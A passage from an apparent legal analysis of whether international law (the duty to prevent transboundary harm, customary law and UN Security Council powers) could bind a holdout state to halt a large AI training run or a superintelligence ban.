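The requirement of physical consequences is harder to meet. A training run uses electricity and produces a large file of numbers. Any disaster would come later, through something the system did or helped someone to do, such as releasing a pathogen or disabling a power grid. Those harms are physical, but more steps separate them from the training run than separated the Trail smelter from the damage to farms downwind. Mass unemployment or political manipulation would probably fall outside the articles.

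The articles are also not a treaty. The General Assembly merely "took note" of them, according to *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2023) by Pemmaraju, the International Law Commission's former special rapporteur on the subject. The Commission's web page *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* lists no treaty based on them. They therefore bind states only where they reflect customary international law.

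No international court has applied the duty of prevention to an AI system. One probably would if the evidence showed that a particular project threatened mass death abroad, since the duty already covers lesser harms such as sulphur fumes. Producing that evidence would be harder than persuading the court that the duty applies.

### The argument from precaution and the right to life

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) derive a duty to regulate AI from a different source, the precautionary principle. They concede that scientists disagree about whether AI threatens human extinction, but argue that the law already has this principle for such cases. As governments worded it in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage.

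Druzin and colleagues then extend the principle beyond the environment. States have written precaution into treaties on chemicals and biotechnology and into the World Trade Organization's food-safety rules, all of which protect human health. The Rio Declaration itself put human beings at the centre of its concerns. They conclude that precaution is a general principle of international law and applies to any technology that might do irreversible harm.

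They then argue that it can oblige states to act as well as permit them to. They rely mainly on a 2011 advisory opinion about seabed mining from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The Tribunal's judges held that a state fails its duty of due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks".

The rest of the argument relies on the right to life, which appears in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and in regional treaties. Druzin and colleagues regard it as customary law that binds every state. It forbids governments to kill arbitrarily and requires them to protect people from dangers that others create. This protective duty matters for AI because private companies build most of the largest models and have no direct obligations under human rights law. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, says that states must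 respond to reasonably foreseeable threats to life and can violate the right even if nobody dies. The European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to dangerous activities such as running a waste dump or a reservoir near people's homes.

Druzin and colleagues conclude from these cases that the duty requires a state to keep assessing the risks of AI and to have laws governing the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous work. They do not specify what form the regulation should take. Even if every step of their argument is correct, it establishes a duty to regulate AI that may threaten extinction, but no particular limit on training.

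### Objections and replies

The legal status of precaution is disputed. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a principle of general or customary law. Arie Trouwborst, a legal scholar, wrote in 2007 that it applied only to the environment. Druzin and colleagues cite both and reply that it has since gained broad support, including in public health.

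The climate opinion partly helps a coalition seeking a prohibition. The International Court of Justice treated precaution as a guide to interpreting other rules, not as a separate obligation to regulate. But it agreed with the Tribunal that precaution is an integral part of due diligence. The coalition could therefore drop the claim about general principles and argue that due diligence requires states to take plausible risks seriously. It would still have to show that the duty of prevention covers AI.

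Critics also object that the probability of harm is too uncertain. John McGinnis, an American law professor, argues that regulation aimed at existential risk from AI should wait, because AI's benefits are substantial and certain while there is no consensus that the risk is real. Precaution can also be a reason against a ban, which might delay life-saving medical treatments. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, has encouraged states to use AI to protect the right to life.

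Druzin and colleagues respond by citing Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar and prominent critic of the precautionary principle, who nonetheless accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. The Court's test weighs both the probability and the severity of harm, so even a small chance of extinction could count heavily. There must still be some evidence of that chance, because otherwise the argument would justify restricting almost anything.

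Human rights courts have sometimes set a much higher threshold for the duty to prevent harm. When the police fail to protect a particular person, the European Court asks whether the authorities knew or ought to have known of a "real and immediate risk". It rejected a complaint from people living near a Swiss nuclear power station because they had not shown a specific, grave and imminent danger. Druzin and colleagues argue that later decisions cover slower and wider threats, citing *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, in which the Human Rights Committee considered sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead. But the Committee did not find a violation of the right to life, so the case is modest support for a duty to stop a danger that scientists still dispute.

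Another dispute is whether a state owes these duties to people abroad. The Covenant protects individuals within a state's territory and subject to its jurisdiction, but the people most worried about a holdout's data centre may live on another continent. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has held that a state can be responsible when activities under its control harm people outside its borders. The European Court rejected a similar theory in a climate case in 2024, and the International Court of Justice left the question open in 2025. The dispute matters less for extinction than for a lesser disaster that struck only foreigners, because a system that killed everyone would kill the holdout's own residents, whom the state undoubtedly has to protect.

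Finally, there may be no court to hear the case, because the ICJ needs the holdout's consent. Druzin and colleagues suggest going to human rights bodies instead, as climate campaigners have done. But individuals can complain to the Human Rights Committee only if their state has accepted that procedure, and they must normally try the national courts first. The Committee's views are also not binding in the way a judgment is. The General Assembly could ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion without the holdout's agreement, but the climate opinion took nearly 28 months from request to delivery, and the hypothetical cluster needs 14.5 days. A duty can exist without a court, but the parties are then left to argue among themselves about whether the holdout has broken it.

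### What due diligence would demand of the holdout

If the holdout state accepts that the duty of prevention covers its project, the climate opinion and the cases it relies on suggest what the state would have to do.

| Duty | What the holdout should do | What would probably breach it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Study the dangers before training starts | Starting with no assessment, or with one that ignores loss of control |
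| Notification and consultation | Give affected states enough detail to judge the risk, and discuss their objections in good faith | Concealing the run, or refusing all discussion |
| Regulation | Pass and enforce rules on who may train such models and how | Leaving the developer to supervise itself |
| Precaution | Act on plausible warnings even if they are uncertain | Carrying on unchanged after tests reveal dangerous behaviour |

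Each state decides what its assessment must contain, but it must consider the nature and size of the project and the likely harm. A serious assessment of a large general-purpose model would probably include tests on smaller models, protection against theft, and conditions for stopping the training run, and a two-page statement that the model is safe would not be enough.

The duty to notify is harder to apply to AI than to a pulp mill. Uruguay knew that its neighbor across the river was Argentina, but a superintelligence would endanger every country, so the holdout might have to notify all of them. A public announcement would not be enough if it did not let other governments judge the risk. The holdout could reasonably withhold some technical details, since publishing them might help others build the same system.

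The International Court of Justice also expects more diligence from a state with money and expertise than from one without them. A government that has spent $625 million on chips could hardly claim that it cannot afford safety staff. Current international standards, even non-binding ones, also help determine what counts as diligent. If most leading AI countries adopted the same tests for dangerous capabilities, a holdout that skipped those tests would find it harder to argue that it had been diligent.

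### Why this falls short of a ban

A holdout could do everything in the table and still train its model. The International Law Commission gave states likely to suffer harm a right to take part in managing the risk, but no right to veto the project. It also said that a failure of prevention does not make the activity itself unlawful. If the states cannot agree, the Commission's final text, *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001), lets any of them require an impartial fact-finding commission, which could investigate the dispute but not order the cluster to shut down.

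The ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is a further problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, took about 5 x 10^24 FLOP to train. The holdout's planned run of 10^25 FLOP is only twice as large. Its lawyers would ask why international law forbids a run of that size when larger ones have ended without disaster. Algorithmic progress is a good reason to negotiate a low ceiling, but a court applying a duty of care would look at the actual project, because runs of equal size can carry very different risks.

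Due diligence could still require a state to stop in an extreme case. If the holdout's own tests showed that it could not control the system, and no safeguard would help, abandoning the run might be the only way to meet the duty. Advocates of a ban think this is already true of superintelligence. If a court accepted their view of the evidence, it could find a duty not to build superintelligence, regardless of the amount of computation involved.

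Druzin and colleagues suggest avoiding that problem by requiring developers to prove their systems safe before releasing them. They admit that this reversal of the burden of proof lacks sufficient international support, and in *Pulp Mills* the ICJ declined to infer such a reversal from the precautionary approach. Proof before release would also come too late if the danger arose during training.

### What would count as a breach

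Passing 10^24 operations would not by itself make the training run a breach. The International Court of Justice took the same approach to greenhouse gases, finding that the wrongful act is a state's failure to meet its obligations, not the emissions alone. The hypothetical holdout runs the data centre itself, so it is responsible for its officials' failures. If a private company ran the data centre, the state would be responsible for failing to regulate the company.

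The coalition might not have to wait for a disaster. The holdout could cite the Court's 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide, which held that a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide occurs. But in the climate opinion, the Court said that responsibility does not depend on damage, and it gave failure to regulate and failure to assess environmental impact as examples of wrongful acts. A missing risk assessment is also much easier to prove than a future extinction.

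Under the climate opinion, any state may complain about a breach, because all states share an interest in commons such as the atmosphere and the high seas. This reasoning does not easily extend to computer chips in a national data centre, which are not a commons. But a state that the holdout should have consulted could complain on its own behalf, and if the risk is extinction, that includes every state.

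The complaining state could demand that the holdout stop the breach and promise not to repeat it. Compensation is less useful, because nobody would be left to pay it after an extinction. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) also finds that the rules on liability for cross-border AI harm are poorly developed.

A breach would also allow countermeasures, but only to make the holdout perform the duty it had broken. If it had failed to assess and consult, the coalition could use countermeasures to press it to do both. Once it had done so properly, the coalition would have to lift them, even if the holdout then went ahead with the run.

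## Whether a ban could become customary law

A state that rejects an AI ban must still guard against serious harm abroad, but that duty does not forbid its training run. A treaty prohibiting the run would bind only the states that joined it. However, under Article 38 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty rule can become customary international law, which also binds states that did not join.

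Parts of the law of war began in treaties and became customary law. The Hague rules on land warfare were set out in a 1907 treaty, and the Nuremberg tribunal later held that by 1939 all "civilized nations" recognised them as customary. That took about thirty years, even though the rules partly restated what armies already accepted.

### The North Sea test

In the 1960s West Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands disagreed about how to divide the bed of the North Sea. The 1958 Geneva Convention on the Continental Shelf favoured boundaries at an equal distance from the neighbouring coasts. Such boundaries would have left West Germany with a small share, because its coast curves inwards. West Germany had signed the convention but never ratified it. Denmark and the Netherlands argued that the equidistance rule still bound it as customary law.

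In the 1969 *North Sea Continental Shelf Cases*, the International Court of Justice rejected the argument that a treaty rule had become binding on a state outside the treaty. The court accepted that this sometimes happens, but warned that such a result is "not lightly to be regarded as having been attained".

The judges first considered the rule itself, which had to be "norm-creating", meaning suitable as a general rule of law. They doubted that equidistance was. Under the convention, it applied only if neighbouring states failed to agree, it had an exception for "special circumstances" that nobody had clearly defined, and states could opt out by making a reservation when they joined.

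The judges then examined state practice, which had to be "both extensive and virtually uniform", include the states whose interests the rule specially affected, and show that states felt legally obliged to act as they did. Denmark and the Netherlands cited about fifteen boundaries as evidence. More than half of the states concerned were parties to the convention or soon became parties, so they were presumably just applying it. The others might have used equidistance because it was convenient. The convention had been in force for less than five years, but the Court said that a short period would not by itself prevent a rule from forming.

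The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) build on this judgment. A customary rule needs both general practice and opinio juris, the acceptance of that practice as law, and anyone asserting the rule must prove each separately. The Commission regards practice without opinio juris as mere usage, and a belief about the law without supporting practice as "mere aspiration".

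According to the Commission, a treaty can write down an existing customary rule, consolidate an emerging one, or lead states to adopt a new practice that they come to accept as law. The first route is the quickest, so a coalition would prefer it and could declare in its treaty that the ban only spells out what the duty to prevent harm already requires. The Commission would treat that declaration as evidence of custom, and give it more weight if more states had negotiated the text, but would still look for matching practice outside the treaty.

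### Which part of a ban could become custom

The draft agreement's promise that no state will build superintelligence or let anyone build it on its territory could serve as a general rule of law. But customary law cannot supply the agreement's many institutions and procedures, such as the appointment of American and Chinese inspectors or the requirement that every government apply to the Coalition Technical Body for approval.

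Custom is also unlikely to settle on a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, because the Technical Body could change the number and better algorithms would achieve the same capability with less computation. Suppose that the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling to a third of the previous year's level, the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, and that custom takes ten years to form. Matching the capability of a 10^24 run would then take about 1.7 x 10^19 FLOP, far below the 10^22 at which the draft agreement starts to require approval. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, but even half that rate of progress would make a fixed number obsolete.

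The simple promise covers only superintelligence, which the holdout's run probably would not produce. So the part of the ban most likely to become customary law would not clearly prohibit the run that the coalition wants to stop.

Drafters can still improve the core rule's chances of becoming customary law by forbidding reservations to it, because the International Court of Justice took the right to make reservations as a sign that equidistance was merely a treaty rule. A withdrawal clause does less damage. In its opinion on nuclear weapons, the Court (1996) noted that no state had ever used the withdrawal clauses in the main humanitarian treaties, which helped to show how widely states accepted the rules.

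### Whose practice counts

The International Law Commission describes specially affected states as those particularly involved in an activity or most likely to be concerned with the rule. For a rule on navigation, they would include coastal states and the states where ships are registered. The Commission adds that the term does not refer to a state's relative power. The United States and China would qualify because their developers train the largest models. The places that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines also have a good claim.

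In his dissent from the 1996 opinion, Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen argued that if a weapon could destroy every state, all states are equally "specially affected", because all would suffer the consequences, whoever owns the weapon. Advocates of a ban believe that superintelligence is dangerous in the same way. On this view, a hundred countries without a frontier laboratory would each have as much say as any of the few that have one. Some lawyers doubt that the category of specially affected states has any real basis in practice.

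Winning this argument would help the coalition less than it might hope. Even if no state's conduct carries extra weight, state practice must still be virtually uniform, and governments have let developers carry out many runs larger than the holdout's. No rule against such runs could exist while the countries most capable of them consider them lawful.

Most governments, around 180, have never trained a large model, but nearly all of them lack the chips, the money or the engineers, so their inaction doesn't show that they are complying with a ban. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that abstaining from an act creates custom only if states are conscious of a duty to abstain. The International Law Commission likewise counts only deliberate abstention, and does not presume that abstention is deliberate.

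A state without chips can still contribute to a customary ban by passing a law against superintelligence, refusing an offer to host a data centre for it, or telling other governments that international law forbids it. The Commission gives more weight to conduct that burdens a state or goes against its clear interests. If a government shut down its own 50,000-chip cluster because it thought the law required this, that would be better evidence of a customary ban than the inaction of fifty governments that never had a cluster.

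Private companies do most frontier AI training, and their conduct does not count as state practice. A pause by every leading laboratory would not create a custom unless governments ordered the pause or endorsed it as a legal requirement. Secret state conduct does not count either until other states learn of it.

Recruiting more parties to a treaty can also make custom harder to prove, a problem known as the Baxter paradox after the American jurist Richard Baxter. When parties comply with a treaty, the treaty explains their conduct, so their compliance does not prove that they also feel bound by custom. As more states join, fewer non-parties remain whose conduct could prove that a custom exists. The Commission softens the paradox by treating near-universal membership as a strong indication of custom. Short of that, the best evidence would come from non-parties that keep to the ban and from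 parties that treat non-parties as legally bound by it.

### The 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons

In 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstances. No state had used one in war since 1945, and the Assembly had been calling their use illegal since 1961. Nuclear weapons would have been a strong case for a customary ban if non-use and majority disapproval were enough to create one.

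In *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the International Court of Justice found by eleven votes to three that neither treaties nor custom contained a comprehensive and universal ban on the threat or use of nuclear weapons. States had usually outlawed weapons of mass destruction through specific treaties, as they did for biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. For nuclear weapons, they had only treaties limiting testing, possession or deployment, and promises not to use them in certain regions or against certain states. The nuclear powers had attached conditions to those promises, and the other parties had not objected. The court thought these treaties might foreshadow a general ban but did not amount to one.

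The policy of deterrence was the main obstacle to the Court finding a customary ban on nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers said they had always reserved the right to use the weapons in self-defence, and that the circumstances justifying their use had fortunately not arisen. Because states were "profoundly divided" over what fifty years of non-use meant, the Court could not find opinio juris, the belief that a practice is legally required.

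The General Assembly's resolutions did not establish a customary ban on the use of nuclear weapons, because several had passed with many negative votes and abstentions. The Court also noted that the 1961 resolution reached its conclusion by applying general rules of law to nuclear weapons, which would have been unnecessary if a specific ban existed. Later resolutions asked states to conclude a convention banning their use. A coalition drafting a resolution on superintelligence faces the same problem, since calling on states to negotiate a ban implies that they do not yet have one.

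The judges did find that using nuclear weapons would generally breach the law of armed conflict, according to the Court's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996*. They split seven to seven, and the president's casting vote decided it. They could not say whether their use would also be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. The finding relied on old rules that protect civilians and forbid unnecessary suffering. Those rules govern how states fight, so they would not help a coalition stop a state from training a model in peacetime.

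### The 2017 ban treaty and its opponents

States that wanted a complete nuclear ban then negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017 and in force since 2021. It forbids developing, testing, possessing or using nuclear weapons, and is the closest existing parallel to a superintelligence ban that the leading developers refuse to join. It has 75 parties and 26 more signatories, a majority of the world's countries, according to the UN News report *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* on allAfrica (2026). Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) reported that none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, and neither have the NATO countries, Japan, South Korea and Australia, which rely on American nuclear protection.

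The treaty's opponents have stayed out of it and have also publicly denied that it contributes to custom. In October 2018 the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France declared that the treaty would not bind them and that they "do not accept any claim" that it contributes to custom (*P5 Joint Statement on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, published by the UK government). India took the same position in the General Assembly's disarmament committee that month, according to a United Nations meeting record. NATO rejected any such argument in December 2020, and its leaders returned to the subject at their 2021 Brussels summit, as the former US State Department adviser Thomas Grant discusses in *The NATO Brussels Communiqué* (2021).

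Chatham House, a London think tank, thinks the treaty is unlikely to contribute to a customary ban. But it notes that NATO statements seldom discuss international law in such detail, and takes this as a sign that the allies took the possibility seriously. Governments' repeated denials also suggest that they fear a new custom could form.

The nuclear ban treaty's first review conference ended in New York on 4 December 2026. Its declaration rejected nuclear deterrence and called on all remaining states to join, according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). After nine years, the parties are still trying to persuade the nuclear powers to accept the ban. A superintelligence ban without the United States and China would probably also have many parties but no legal effect on the states that matter most.

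### Why chemical weapons are different

The ban on using chemical weapons has gone much further. States outlawed asphyxiating projectiles among themselves in 1899 and the use of poison gas in war in 1925. In 1993 they agreed to a convention that prohibits all use and requires parties to destroy their stockpiles. The United States and Russia, which had by far the largest declared stocks, joined and have finished destroying them. Only a few states have not joined.

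Governments also describe the chemical weapons ban as applying to everyone. In 2018 the states in the International Partnership against Impunity for the Use of Chemical Weapons defended norms against the use of these weapons "by anyone, anywhere, under any circumstances". The nuclear powers issued no comparable statement about nuclear weapons.

The behaviour of accused governments is even better evidence. Syria was not a party to the 1993 convention when its government was accused of a sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013. It had joined the 1925 protocol, but it was doubtful whether that text covered civil wars. Syria denied the attack and did not claim a right to use gas. The International Law Commission says that a breach need not weaken a customary rule, particularly when the state denies the breach or expresses support for the rule. By contrast, governments that host large AI training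 runs tend to announce them proudly.

Even for chemical weapons, the most firmly established customary rule is the ban on use. A customary ban on developing or stockpiling them is harder to prove, because nearly all the states that observe one are already bound by the Chemical Weapons Convention. Gas attacks also produce victims and therefore protests, which give other governments repeated occasions to say what they think the law is. If advocates of a superintelligence ban are right about the danger, governments may not get repeated occasions to respond to violations, because the first could be catastrophic.

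### States that object

If a customary ban did form, a state that had consistently opposed it could still avoid it as a persistent objector. The International Court of Justice recognised this possibility in a 1951 dispute between Britain and Norway over fishing limits. Britain argued that a coastal state could close off a bay only if it was no more than ten miles wide. The Court found that no such general rule existed, and added that it would not have applied to Norway anyway, because Norway had always opposed it.

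According to the International Law Commission, a state can exempt itself from a new customary rule only by objecting while the rule is still forming. It must object clearly, tell other states, and repeat the objection when silence would suggest a change of mind. It also has to prove that it did all this. If it later abandons its objection, even in return for aid or chips, the rule binds it.

The hypothetical holdout has not yet met these conditions. Its announcement of a training run shows that it wants to train a model, but not what it thinks of an emerging legal rule. A short diplomatic note to other governments objecting to the rule would be enough to start with, and would take almost no effort. Custom would therefore bind states that had not been paying attention more easily than a government determined to go ahead.

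A state's failure to react to a practice may count as acceptance if the state knew of the practice, had time to respond and had a reason to do so. Coalition members could make silence more likely to count as acceptance by writing to every non-party, stating that building superintelligence is unlawful and asking for a reply. Some governments would say nothing and find it harder to object later. Others would object at once, and if enough did, they would prevent the rule from forming for any state.

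### Rules that admit no objector

A persistent objector is still bound by a peremptory norm, a rule that no treaty can override. The International Law Commission's *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2022) lists eight such norms, including the prohibitions of aggression, genocide, slavery and torture, and the basic rules of international humanitarian law. The list, which the Commission describes as non-exhaustive, includes no ban on developing a particular weapon or technology.

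Peremptory status would greatly help the coalition. The holdout could not plead necessity or any other excuse for a breach. Every state could demand that the holdout stop, and all states would have a duty to cooperate, by lawful means, to end a serious breach. Any treaty to build superintelligence jointly would be void.

To claim this status, the coalition would first have to show that the ban was already a general rule of international law, most likely through custom. The claim would therefore not normally spare it from having to prove custom. It would also need separate evidence that "a very large and representative majority" of states accepted that no exception or opt-out was allowed. Not every state would have to agree, so one holdout could not block the claim.

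In *The UN International Law Commission fiddles as the Earth burns*, Ramcharan argues for "instant jus cogens" in response to threats to the survival of the Earth and its inhabitants. He had climate change and gross violations of human rights in mind, but anyone who expects superintelligence to cause extinction could make the same argument. However, the Commission's criteria contain no exception for emergencies. The existing prohibition of genocide would not cover a government that recklessly built a dangerous system, because genocide requires an intent to destroy a group.

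A peremptory ban might also be more permanent than its supporters want. Scher and colleagues propose to halt premature work on superintelligence, but would allow it to resume if researchers learned to do it safely. States can change a peremptory norm only by creating another of the same rank. For work to resume without a new norm, the original rule would have to be narrower, such as a prohibition on building a superintelligence that nobody knows how to control.

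### Security Council debates and human control of weapons

The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* (2026) makes a more optimistic argument about AI and custom. Speakers in the Council's repeated debates on AI have used phrases such as "meaningful human control", the idea that people should keep real authority over decisions to use force. The Center argues that repeating such concepts in Council debates, General Assembly resolutions and reports by the Secretary-General builds both state practice and opinio juris.

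This is partly right, since the International Law Commission accepts that practice can consist of words and that public statements can be evidence of what states believe the law is. But a report by the Secretary-General is not state practice, and a minister who calls human control desirable, or asks for a treaty to require it, has not said that the law already requires it. Repeated statements would also have to match what armed forces do with their weapons. The Center itself expects the permanent members that are developing military AI to resist regulation of it.

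The bigger difficulty for the coalition is that human control of weapons and a ban on superintelligence are different rules. A state could require an officer to approve every strike and still train the largest model in the world, or renounce superintelligence and still deploy simple drones that choose their own targets. Even a firmly established custom on human control of weapons would therefore not restrict the holdout's civilian data centre.

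The texts that governments have agreed on weigh against a ban on developing AI. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that they treat the arrival of AI as inevitable and balance its opportunities against its risks. In the declaration of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, governments warned of possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from advanced models but also praised AI's "enormous global opportunities". These commitments are mostly non-binding, but lawyers for a state that rejected a ban could still cite them as evidence that states expect to manage AI development rather than end it.

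### What a forming rule would look like

Evidence of a customary ban would come from what governments did and the reasons they gave. The table applies the Commission's approach to some events that might follow a treaty.

| Event | State practice? | Opinio juris? |
|---|---|---|
| A state without chips trains no large model | No | No |
| A company pauses its own training | No, unless a government requires or adopts the pause | No |
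| A party obeys the treaty | Yes | Not by itself, since the treaty explains it |
| A non-party bans superintelligence and says that international law requires this | Yes | Yes |
| The General Assembly declares superintelligence unlawful without opposition | Yes, in the form of votes and statements | Probably, if states explain their votes in legal terms |
| Parties protest that a non-party's project is illegal | Yes | Yes |
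| A state caught building superintelligence denies it | Contrary practice, but the denial supports the rule | Some evidence that it accepts the rule |

The strongest sign that a ban was becoming customary law would be the United States and China stopping large training runs and saying that every state had a legal duty to do so. Other governments could then follow their example or contest the claim. If the two countries called the halt a bargain between themselves, it would not become customary law, however long it lasted.

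There is no minimum period for a customary rule to form, although the Commission rejects "instant custom". The continental shelf is one of the faster examples. In 1945 President Truman claimed the resources of the seabed off the American coast, other coastal states made similar claims, and the Court later treated the basic rights in the 1958 convention as reflecting custom that already existed or was emerging. That took about thirteen years, and the rule gave coastal states something they wanted. The ban on chemical weapons required states to give something up, and seventy years passed between the 1925 protocol and a 1995 ruling in which the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found a general consensus that the ban on use extended to civil wars. The nuclear powers have resisted a customary ban on their own weapons for more than seventy years.

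A customary ban on superintelligence might form in ten or fifteen years if the United States and China supported it, few states objected and the rule was simply worded. Without the support of those two countries, it probably would not form. If the hypothetical holdout completes its run before the rule exists, the rule will not make the run unlawful retroactively.

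## How the Security Council could bind every UN member

A customary ban would take years to form, and determined opponents could stay outside it, but the UN Security Council could forbid the holdout's training run in a single vote. The Council has fifteen members, and its decisions bind all 193 UN members, including those that opposed them. The hypothetical holdout is a UN member, so it could reject the draft agreement and still come under the same legal duty through a Council decision.

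The Council has never given such an order about civilian computing. It has ordered particular governments to give up weapons, and since 2001 it has sometimes made rules for every government. Lawyers broadly accept that it can give orders to a particular government, but they disagree about whether it can make general law.

### From a threat to an order

Under Article 24 of the UN Charter, members give the Council primary responsibility for international peace and security, and agree that it acts on their behalf. Before it can use its strongest powers, which are in Chapter VII, the Council must determine under Article 39 that there is a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression". The Charter does not define a threat to the peace or set a standard of proof, and a state can threaten the peace without breaking any law. The coalition could therefore go to the Council even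 if the holdout had assessed the risks of its project, consulted other states and met every other duty it owed.

Under Article 40, the Council may call for provisional measures before deciding on further ones, without affecting the parties' legal claims. In 1987 it demanded a ceasefire between Iran and Iraq under Articles 39 and 40. A temporary halt to a training run while experts examined it would suit Article 40, and governments unsure of the danger might support a halt more readily than a permanent ban.

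Article 41 covers measures short of armed force. Its examples include cutting off trade, transport and "other means of communication", so the Council could stop the holdout's chip imports and its use of foreign data centres over the internet. The Council can go beyond these examples, as it did when it relied on Article 41 to create war crimes tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda.

Article 42 lets the Council use force if it considers that peaceful measures would be inadequate or have proved inadequate. It does not have to try sanctions first. The Charter's drafters expected members to place troops at the Council's disposal through special agreements, but no state has ever made one. The Council instead authorises willing states to act, as it did in 1990 when it allowed "all necessary means" to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. An order to stop training an AI model would not permit states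 to use force unless the Council added that authorisation.

UN members must obey the Security Council's decisions because, in Article 25 of the UN Charter, they agree to "accept and carry out" them. Article 48 lets the Council choose whether all members or only some must act, so it could give special tasks to the few countries that export AI chips or the machines that make them.

Under Article 103, a member's obligations under the Charter prevail over its obligations under any other international agreement. After the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988, the United States and Britain demanded that Libya surrender two suspects. Libya argued that a 1971 convention on aviation security allowed it to try them at home. The Council ordered Libya to comply with the demand in March 1992. Two weeks later the ICJ refused to protect Libya's claimed rights while it considered the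 case, because the duty to obey the Council appeared to prevail over the convention.

If the Council ordered all members to stop supplying chips to the holdout, Article 103 of the UN Charter would give that order priority over any trade treaty that entitled the holdout to buy them. The draft agreement cannot override those treaties.

Article 2(7) forbids the UN to intervene in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, which a holdout might say include its data centre, but the article makes an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII. A coalition that wants to enforce a prohibition against a data centre inside an unwilling state therefore has good reason to invoke that chapter explicitly.

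### Consent given on joining the UN

These powers rest on the consent each member gave when it accepted the Charter, and that consent covers the Council's future decisions.

South Africa disputed how far this promise goes. The General Assembly had ended South Africa's mandate to govern Namibia in 1966, and in 1970 the Council declared South Africa's continued presence there illegal. The International Court of Justice (1971) advised that the Council's decision bound every UN member, including states that had voted against it and states without a seat on the Council. The Court also rejected the argument that Article 25 applies only to enforcement under Chapter VII, because the article refers to the Council's decisions in general. If it covered only enforcement decisions, it would be superfluous, since Articles 48 and 49 already make those binding.

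Consent of this kind is very general. Marschik (2005) points out in *The Security Council as World Legislator* that when the Council legislates under Chapter VII, it overrides both a state's freedom to refuse a new rule and the equality of states in making law. A binding resolution would still apply to the holdout, however often it objected.

A state could not be sure of escaping a Security Council prohibition by leaving the UN. The Charter has no withdrawal clause, although the conference that adopted it accepted that a state might leave in exceptional circumstances. Indonesia announced its departure in January 1965 and had returned by September 1966. The UN treated its absence as a pause in cooperation, so Indonesia did not have to reapply for membership.

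Taiwan, the main maker of advanced chips, is a more awkward gap because it has no seat at the UN, where the People's Republic of China represents China. Taiwan has voluntarily applied UN sanctions on North Korea, and a coalition would want a similar commitment on chips before relying on a Council embargo.

The Charter offers one other way to bind members that object. Under Article 108, an amendment takes effect for all members once two thirds of the General Assembly has adopted it and two thirds of UN members, including the five permanent members of the Council, have ratified it. In principle, 129 states could write an AI ban into the Charter. Governments have used the procedure only to enlarge UN bodies and change voting rules, and each amendment took more than a year and a half to take effect.

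### Orders to a named state

The Council has several times ordered individual governments to give up weapons. After a military coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, Resolution 687 of April 1991 required Iraq to accept the destruction of its chemical and biological weapons and of all its ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. It also forbade Iraq to acquire nuclear weapons. No treaty limited the range of Iraq's missiles. The Council set that limit for Iraq alone, and it might set a limit in FLOP for the holdout in the same way.

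However, Iraq had invaded its neighbour and lost a war, and the formal ceasefire depended on Iraq accepting the resolution. The case is therefore weak evidence about a state that has not attacked anyone.

North Korea is a better precedent. In October 2006, five days after its first nuclear test, the Council adopted Resolution 1718. It ordered North Korea to abandon its nuclear weapons and programmes and to comply strictly with the obligations of parties to the NPT, a treaty North Korea said it had left. The resolution also banned sales to North Korea of weapons, nuclear technology and luxury goods, and called on other states to inspect its cargo. The Council thus imposed a treaty's duties on a state that claimed to be outside the treaty, after a test on that state's own territory. North Korea rejected the resolution the same day and carried out five more nuclear tests by 2017.

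Syria received a similar order in September 2013, about five weeks after the sarin attack near Damascus. In Resolution 2118 the Council determined that the use of chemical weapons in Syria threatened international peace and security, and decided that Syria must not use, develop, produce, acquire or keep them. It based these duties on Article 25, without declaring that it was acting under Chapter VII, and threatened Chapter VII measures only if Syria disobeyed. Syria had already agreed to join the Chemical Weapons Convention under threat of American air strikes, so the Council was reinforcing a commitment Syria had already made. Inspectors removed the stockpile that Syria declared, but international investigators later found that its forces had used chemical weapons again.

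The Council treated India and Pakistan far more gently. Both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and neither had joined the NPT. That June, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1172, which condemned the tests and demanded no further tests. The resolution only "called upon" the two governments to stop developing nuclear weapons, and urged them to join the NPT. It did not invoke Chapter VII or impose sanctions, and both countries kept their weapons.

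The Council may respond to similar conduct in different ways, and its members decide how far to go. It reprimanded India and Pakistan in 1998, in Resolution 1172, but imposed an order and a trade embargo on North Korea in 2006. Legal rules don't account for the difference. A state that rejected an AI prohibition could reasonably expect a response closer to the 1998 reprimand if it had a large economy and friends on the Council.

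### Rules for every state

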